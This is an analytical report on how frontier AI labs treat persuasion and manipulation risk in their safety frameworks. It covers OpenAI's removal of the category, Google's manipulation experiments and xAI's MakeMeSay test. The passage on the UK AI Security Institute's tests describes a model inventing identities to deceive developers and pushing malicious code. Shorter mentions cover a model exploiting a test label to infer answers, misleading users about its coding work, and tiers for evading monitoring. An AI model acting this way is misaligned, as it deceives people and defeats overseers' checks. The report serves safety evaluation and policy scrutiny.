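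When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it gave up commitments about future models. Under the 2023 framework, it had to test persuasion before, during and after training, and again whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, had to report the results every month to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. After April 2025, OpenAI could still test for persuasion, but its framework no longer required it to do so or to publish the results.

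It also gave up the rule that would have stopped a release. OpenAI's own 2023 scenario of a high persuasion rating shows how this would have worked:

1. The Preparedness team's monthly report raises the persuasion rating of a newly trained model to high and sets out the evidence.
2. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI now cannot go ahead with deployment until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. It must also protect the model from theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups.
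3. The Preparedness team consults other teams and proposes safeguards. The group agrees, OpenAI's leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule it.
4. The team keeps testing the model with and without safeguards for the rest of its development. Without them it stays at high, and with them it stays at medium.
5. An outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and the company approves the release.

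If OpenAI trained the same model under the 2025 framework, nobody would have to measure its persuasiveness, so the evidence in the first step might never exist. If a team produced that evidence anyway, no rule would require the company to delay the release or tighten security. OpenAI would rely on the Model Spec and its usage policies instead.

However, the old rule was weaker than it looks in the scenario. It would only have delayed the model, and OpenAI had defined the "high" level vaguely. The company's leadership could also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch post on the revision, said that OpenAI had ignored its promises to have independent auditors check its scorecards and to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. OpenAI might therefore have skipped parts of the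 process in the scenario, or never have rated a model "high".

When OpenAI removed persuasion, the public lost a regular rating that it could compare from one model to the next. Some of that information would have been lost even if persuasion had stayed, because OpenAI abolished the medium level in the same revision. But OpenAI would still have had to publish its persuasion test results with each major release, so readers could have tracked the scores.

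The revision also removed a process that might have caught new kinds of persuasion risk. In 2023, OpenAI admitted that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete and set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites this workstream as something the industry has since lost. It gave nine of the twelve companies it assessed 0% for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three no more than 10%. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought OpenAI's process had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

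OpenAI could still make persuasion a tracked category again. It promised to review its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learned something significant, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Reactions to the revision

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered responses for Fortune the day after the announcement. They reported in the headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a "critical risk". The phrase did not refer to the framework's critical level, which persuasion had never come close to in a published rating.

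Much of the criticism was about other parts of the revision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, warned of a race to the bottom in response to the clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor does something that prompts it to. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risks, also warned of a race to the bottom, and Goldman and Kahn presented his warning as a response to the same clause.

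Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might give risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. She did not single out persuasion, and the published ratings only partly fit her description, because persuasion had never been rated above medium and OpenAI kept tracking biology, the category closest to high.

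Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed objection to the removal of persuasion itself. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the 2023 framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that many persuasion problems need a response from society, and that other teams at OpenAI could deal with the risks of a model rated medium. But he did not believe that society, even with advance warning, could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He thought OpenAI should also remain responsible for persuasion risks at the high level. He argued that a preparedness framework should measure risks long before they become serious.

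Mowshowitz also argued that persuasion can keep people from correcting the harm it causes. People usually correct a harm after they notice it and want it to stop, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong, or even that the model was not very persuasive. The harm might be reversible in theory, but nobody would try to reverse it. He thought this problem would begin well below the critical level. He gave no evidence that any model was near that point, and the effects OpenAI had measured for GPT-4o's voice mostly faded within a week. His argument is stronger as a reason to keep measuring persuasion than as a claim about the models of 2025.

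Others were concerned about who might be persuaded and why OpenAI had made the change. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutions, said that OpenAI had ignored context and argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Measuring the average effect on adult volunteers would not reveal those dangers. But many of the harms she had in mind might fall below the framework's threshold, which is based on deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

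Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation to fight AI-manipulated media, called the removal a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue, but offered no evidence that it was. The removal made no existing product easier to sell, so any commercial benefit would have to come from avoiding delays to future models.

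Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules on how people use its models. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's ability to persuade was still contested. Regulators were not clearly taking on this role at the time. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory.

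An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the removal, speaking to Fortune anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that the risk is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn illustrated that ambivalence with research from Cornell and MIT, which found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, though the same ability would help someone who wanted to spread them.

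Stein-Perlman criticized much of the rest of the framework but wrote that removing persuasion "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but not very worried about AI changing people's views, which was what OpenAI had mostly measured. If he is right that OpenAI was testing the less dangerous part of the category, that is at least as good a reason to replace the tests with better ones as to drop the category.

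## How has OpenAI rated the three risks since the removal?

OpenAI raised its rating for biology to High in July 2025. It raised its rating for cyber to High in February 2026 and to Critical, the top of its scale, that September. It has not rated persuasion since removing the category. Before the removal, in August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o higher for persuasion (medium) than for cyber (low).

| Model | Date | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement | Persuasion |
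|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High | Not rated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Below High | Not rated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | High | High | Below High | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | High | High | Below High | Not rated |
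| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High | Critical | High | Not rated |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High | Not rated |

OpenAI never put persuasion and cyber on a common scale, and since April 2025 it has rated cyber but not persuasion. The table therefore can't show whether persuasion has become more or less dangerous than cyber.

### Biology: High as a precaution

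In June 2025, OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. A month later, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High for biology and applied the safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

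More than a year later, the rating is still partly precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model can fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI based the threshold for each test on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
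| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes only from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column treats every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions and a refusal would otherwise count as a wrong answer. This gives an upper bound on the score Astra could get if it answered every question. In the third test, Astra exceeds the threshold only with this adjustment. OpenAI concluded that Astra passed three of the four tests, but it suspects that two of the four have become too easy to be informative and says that further laboratory trials could change the rating.

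To be rated Critical in biology, a model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI now uses four tests of biological design and prediction as indirect evidence of whether a model can do either. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals, and OpenAI compares its answers with unpublished laboratory results. Astra's best score on this test was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75, and it also fell short on the other three.

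OpenAI admits that the thresholds for three of these tests were difficult to set. It set provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one, early versions of a model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software.

One possible explanation for persuasion's removal is that it is difficult to measure. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with biological risk and responded with provisional thresholds, indirect measures and replacement tests.

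### Cyber: from High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

Six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

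The Critical level is somewhat easier to reach than it was in 2023. The original definition referred to unknown flaws in all software, while the current one refers to many well-defended critical systems. A model can also still qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal, but the target must now be well defended.

OpenAI's evidence included ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from its training. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol at most 5.5%. Astra also found two flaws that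 nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

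In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results fit poorly with the rating, whose definition depends on hardened targets. The rating seems to be based mainly on OpenAI's own browser and operating-system tests.

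In 2024, GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI has since retired its capture-the-flag hacking tests because its models do too well on them for the scores to be useful. It has published no comparable series of scores for persuasion over these two years, so readers can't tell whether its models' persuasive ability grew as quickly, or at all.

By November, the smaller model in OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 family had also reached the Critical threshold for cyber. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet it. He also praises OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

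### What a High or Critical rating paid for

The ratings determine where OpenAI puts some of its most expensive safeguards. When someone uses GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation falls under cybersecurity or under biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model assesses how dangerous the response is and can block it. OpenAI built this system for the two areas where its ratings required safeguards.

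OpenAI also searched extensively for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, counting only what was used to run the model under attack. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks too. OpenAI runs separate access programmes for biologists and security researchers who have legitimate reasons to do sensitive work.

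The model may refuse a request for help with political manipulation, or OpenAI may ban the account, but no rating required OpenAI to show that safeguards like these were sufficient.

### What OpenAI still measures that is close to persuasion

No main heading in the GPT-6 Astra system card is about persuasion, manipulation or political bias, but several of the card's tests measure related behaviour.

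| What the test measures | Heading in the card | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model encourages emotional reliance in long conversations | Health | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Whether it does so with users under 18 | Model Safety | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Whether it misleads users about its coding work | Alignment | GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often |
| Whether it attacks outsiders during a hacking test, including by deceiving people | Alignment | Did so in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
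| Whether hidden instructions in emails or web pages can hijack it | Robustness | Resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Emotional reliance is the closest of these to the old category. OpenAI said in February 2025 that real influence operations often involve it, and in October 2025 said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. In the current version of the test, another AI plays a difficult user over a long conversation, and OpenAI calculates the share of the model's replies that comply with its policies. Under those policies, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. With teenagers, it must not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

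These tests show how the model behaves when it is trying to follow its rules. They involve no human participants and can't show how much influence the model would have if somebody told it to manipulate a user, so a model could get a perfect score and still be extremely persuasive.

In October 2025, OpenAI also published a separate evaluation of political bias. It tested whether ChatGPT's answers were slanted, for instance because the model gave its own political opinions or covered only one side. Slant is different from persuasiveness, because a balanced model might still be very good at changing minds when a campaign asks it to.

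The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra's alignment before its release. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects unrelated to the task. It invented identities to deceive developers and made honest contributions to win their trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, such attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

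In 2023, OpenAI would probably have counted this as persuasion, since its sample scorecard put a similar backdoor test under that heading. But the institute tested whether Astra would attempt such a deception, not how well it would succeed. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the test did not show whether a real developer would have believed Astra. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation.

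The card contains far more evidence on whether people and other AI agents can manipulate Astra than on whether Astra can manipulate people. In one test, OpenAI left messages on a simulated board that urged the model to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to run these tests, since customers won't trust an agent with their email if a stranger can redirect the agent.

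### What European and Californian law require

On 10 July 2025, three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but signatories, including OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter returns to persuasion by naming harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. This partly addressed a concern in the European Parliament that the final text would leave such testing voluntary.

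The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths, because the AI Act's idea of systemic risk also covers serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

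For each systemic risk, a signatory must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The normal method is to define risk tiers, and the Code sets three conditions for them:

1. The tiers describe what a model can do. They may also take into account how it tends to behave or how likely harm is.
2. The developer can measure whether a model has reached them.
3. At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached.

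Under the Code, a developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, except for the four risks the Code names, which include harmful manipulation as well as cyber and CBRN. Signatories must also test their models for each risk and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a qualitative estimate is enough.

California took a narrower approach. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of the following:

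- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law covers persuasion only indirectly. The theft it covers includes theft by false pretences, so an enormous scam that a model ran by itself could qualify. A political group's use of a model to mislead millions of voters would not qualify, even if it changed the result of an election. A developer could therefore comply with the law without testing persuasion.

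### Why manipulation has no tier in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has to satisfy both laws. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation among its four categories, as the Code requires, but handles it differently from the other three.

| Risk category | Tiers | Does OpenAI estimate severity and probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes |
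| CBRN | Three | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Still developing an approach |

OpenAI describes harmful manipulation in a short paragraph instead of the table of tiers it uses for the other categories. It calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it has not described any tier. It also argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are easier to address by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

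The newness of harmful manipulation as a risk is a weak explanation for why OpenAI has not published tiers for it. Harmful manipulation was a fairly new legal category in 2026, but OpenAI had defined levels of persuasion in December 2023 and tested GPT-4o against them in 2024. OpenAI called most of those levels speculative, but it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and still published three of them. For example, a model reaches the second tier if it can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI could have published provisional tiers for manipulation in the same way.

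OpenAI uses tiers to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It has no tiers for manipulation, so although it can still make that judgement, outsiders don't know what level of ability would lead it to add safeguards or delay a release.

OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the Code's. It refers to distorting behaviour and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The Code also covers beliefs and emphasises long, personalised conversations, so it would apply to a chatbot that manipulates an official over several weeks without any wider campaign. Monitoring for networks of fake accounts would probably miss such a chatbot.

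The published document alone does not meet the Code's requirements on manipulation. OpenAI may still have kept its commitment, because the document only summarizes the safety framework that the Code requires, and the full version could contain tiers that the public hasn't seen. If the full version has no tiers for manipulation either, OpenAI's preference for monitoring would not excuse the omission, since the Code rules out alternatives to tiers for this risk.

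The cyber tiers may also need revision. The top tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, which Astra has now met. Unless OpenAI has added another tier since May, its published list no longer has one above Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI has promised to review the document at least once every 12 months and to draw up a plan if it finds it is not following the Code. It is also revising the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the revision in August, OpenAI said the new version would bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but it did not mention persuasion.

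## How do Google, Anthropic, xAI and others treat persuasion?

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It has since published experiments with more than 10,000 participants on how well one of its models can manipulate people. xAI also tests for manipulation, using a word game between two AI models. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon set no threshold for persuasion in the frameworks they published in 2024 and early 2025.

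### Google's manipulation threshold

The first two versions of Google's framework, from May 2024 and February 2025, had no threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added one in the third version on 22 September 2025, a little over two months after the EU's Code of Practice named harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess.

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" during interactions with people in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. This must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

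An experiment can test the first half of this definition, at least roughly, but the second half is much harder to test. Google doesn't list the high-stakes contexts in the framework and, unlike OpenAI, doesn't put a number on severe harm. Still, Google's level is easier to work with than OpenAI's old "country-wide change agent", because it describes an effect on people that researchers can look for.

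Google labels its manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. OpenAI has given almost the same reason for its own approach, which has no tiers. Despite the label, a Google model that reaches the manipulation level goes through the same process as one that reaches the cyber or CBRN level.

Google sets an alert threshold a little below each level, to warn it that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model does reach the level, Google develops safeguards and writes a safety case, which is an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before Google releases the model outside the company. If competitors' models are just as capable and less well protected, the body may take that into account,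 which could make a release easier to justify.

Google also recommends how well a developer should protect a model at each level from theft. It makes the same recommendation for all three kinds of misuse, but for different reasons.

| Risk | What a model at the level can do | Google's reasons for its security recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could be very damaging. But the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
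| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated cyberdefence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse |

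Google calls the recommended standard Security Level 2+. It builds on the second of the research organisation RAND's security levels for protecting model weights, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks and a 24-hour incident response team. Google raised its recommendation for all three risks to this standard in April 2026.

Google's reasoning about manipulation resembles OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. OpenAI used this argument to explain why it would stop tracking persuasion risk, whereas Google had already decided to track it and used the argument to decide how much security the risk warranted. Google cites no evidence in its framework that social defences against manipulation work.

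In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It has set one for CBRN but not for manipulation or cyber, although it says it may add more. This gap could matter a good deal for manipulation, because many of its likely harms, such as large numbers of people losing modest sums of money, might be significant without being severe. A model could become much better at manipulating people without crossing any threshold, as was also possible under OpenAI's old medium rating.

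### How Google measures manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is Google's most detailed account of its tests. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people facts and arguments they can examine for themselves.

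The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and all followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave their view on a question as a number from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly put them in one of three groups. In the first, people talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. People in the third group turned over cards with information on them and did not talk to an AI at all.
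3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They had a chance to act on it, once by making a commitment in principle and once by giving up or risking money.
5. The researchers told them what had really been going on.

The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison was between a slanted conversation and slanted reading material. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an additional $1 bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to have side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or trade their bonus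 for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaigning groups, the funds and the supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues reported the effects as odds ratios. If half the people who talked to the model signed a petition and a third of those who read the cards did, the odds of signing would be 1 to 1 and 1 to 2, for an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference. The table shows where they found statistically significant differences between groups.

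| Subject | Held their original view more strongly | Switched sides | Made a commitment in principle | Gave up or risked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups did so more than the card group | Both AI groups more than the card group | Both AI groups more than the card group | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both AI groups more than the card group, and the manipulative model most of all | Both AI groups more than the card group | No significant difference | Both AI groups more than the card group |
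| Health | The model told not to deceive did worse than the cards | The manipulative model did better than the other two | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemini 3 Pro could therefore influence what people did as well as what they thought, at least when the stakes were low. The tests that showed this went further than those OpenAI published for GPT-4o, which measured only opinions and hypothetical party preferences. But the effects depended heavily on the subject. The model got people to risk money on an investment but not to spend it on a political cause, and it was sometimes less effective than a set of cards on health.

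Results in India also differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while US and UK results were often similar. A developer that tests only British or American volunteers may therefore learn little about its model's effects elsewhere.

The researchers also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they called propensity. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. After checking another AI model's judgement against human ratings, they used it to search the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common.

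The first model used these tactics more than three times as often, yet it was not significantly better at changing people's political views. Ordinary one-sided argument may have caused most of the change, or a small amount of manipulation may already have been enough. Either way, a developer could not judge how influential a model is by counting the manipulative phrases it uses. The results also complicate a threshold that covers only manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effect of manipulative tactics from that of fair ones, so Google's test for harmful manipulation partly measures persuasion in general, the category OpenAI dropped.

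The study can't show how the model compares with a skilled person, because no group talked to a human persuader. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did make that comparison. Comparing the model with cards fits Google's framework, which focuses on the harm that generative AI adds, but a campaign trying to manipulate voters without AI would have better tools than cards. The researchers also measured beliefs and actions soon after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the effects last.

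The study's largest limitation is that it could not test severe harm, because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers. They instead used small stakes and looked for signs of a risk that might add up across a population. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google is now exploring how to ethically test influence on deeply held beliefs, where people might be easier to influence, and plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act on their own. It has also released the study materials so that others can repeat the work.

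### How Google rated Gemini 3 Pro

Google had used a smaller version of this experiment to decide whether it could release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and said the results were not close to the alert threshold. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level.

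The report doesn't give the value of that alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was. A study of this size could also miss a modest improvement from one model to the next. If each model is compared only with the one before, several such improvements could add up without any being significant, although a fixed alert threshold should guard against this.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when Google told it to persuade and when Google only asked it to help a simulated user decide. This did not affect the rating. Google relies mainly on how effective the manipulation is, because the threshold concerns what somebody could deliberately do with the model. Google said it would keep monitoring the model's tendency to use these tactics and look into further safeguards.

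Google published more of its reasoning on cyber. Gemini 3 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulated complete attacks, and Google concluded that it had not reached the cyber level itself. For CBRN, the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not pass it under a framework that Google had since recalibrated, but Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

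In November 2025 Google considered its model closest to the threshold in cyber. OpenAI has also rated cyber as its most advanced risk since September 2026. But Google's three thresholds don't share a common scale, and neither do OpenAI's ratings. Google had also done more to work out what level would be dangerous in cyber than in manipulation. Its staff had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. For manipulation, they drew on earlier research into possible harms and concentrated on the areas that internal experts thought least remote. The report contains no comparable study of past manipulation campaigns.

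Outside testers instead examined whether Gemini 3 Pro would help with extremism or attacks on democracy. They sent it about 75,000 prompts and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), however, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, even without a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics.

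The two findings are compatible, since a model can give few overtly harmful answers across a broad set of prompts and still comply when asked directly to persuade. Neither finding shows whether the model's arguments would convince anyone. But Kowal and colleagues' result makes the rating more important, because if Gemini 3 Pro seldom refused such requests, its safety in this area depended largely on not being very persuasive, which Google's human studies were meant to establish. Those studies did not cover topics like terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately.

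These findings may not hold for Google's newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several that came after Gemini 3 Pro, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced another Gemini 4 model. Manipulation has also become a larger part of Google's assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to it, compared with about 12 for CBRN and 7 for cyber. However, the report's chapter on safeguards has sections on how well they cover cyber and CBRN misuse and resist jailbreaks in those areas, but no equivalent sections on manipulation.

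### xAI's word game

xAI, which develops the Grok models, groups harmful manipulation with CBRN and cyber as a "dual-use" capability. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the concern is that a model with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could run large disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to work out what is true.

xAI tests for this with MakeMeSay, OpenAI's game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok had 15 turns to succeed against a non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 Mini.

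Grok 4.20 won 8% of its MakeMeSay games, while the older Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI noted that MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test of manipulation, and concluded from the poor score that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

This argument is weak because the game isn't an easier version of what xAI is worried about. Steering a chatbot towards a particular word is a different task from changing a voter's mind, and a model could be bad at one and good at the other. The game involves no people, no political or personal beliefs, and no attempt to get anyone to act against their interests. It does measure whether a model can pursue a hidden goal through a conversation without revealing it, which is one part of manipulation.

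The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of skill at the game. xAI doesn't report how many games it ran or how well a person would do. Grok 4.20 did worse than the older model, though it improved on most of the biology, chemistry and cyber tests in the same model card. It may be less manipulative, or it may just be less suited to this game. OpenAI's results on the same game aren't a useful comparison, because its models played against GPT-4o.

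xAI used a different standard for each of the three risks. In biology and chemistry, it compared Grok 4.20 with human scores, found that the model matched or beat them on questions of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and added filters that block requests for restricted information. In cyber, it compared the model with other companies' models and decided that the risk was not substantially higher because Grok was not ahead of them. In manipulation, a low score on one test was enough. The card gives no score on any of these tests that would have required xAI to add safeguards or delay the release.

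Another result in the card may matter more for influence campaigns. xAI tested how often Grok went along with misuse when encouraged to by the system prompt, the instructions set by whoever is running the model. Grok 4.20 did so in 32% of cases, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model having become better at following system prompts. The test covered misuse in general, but a group running hundreds of persuasive accounts would probably use the system prompt to instruct the model.

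### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

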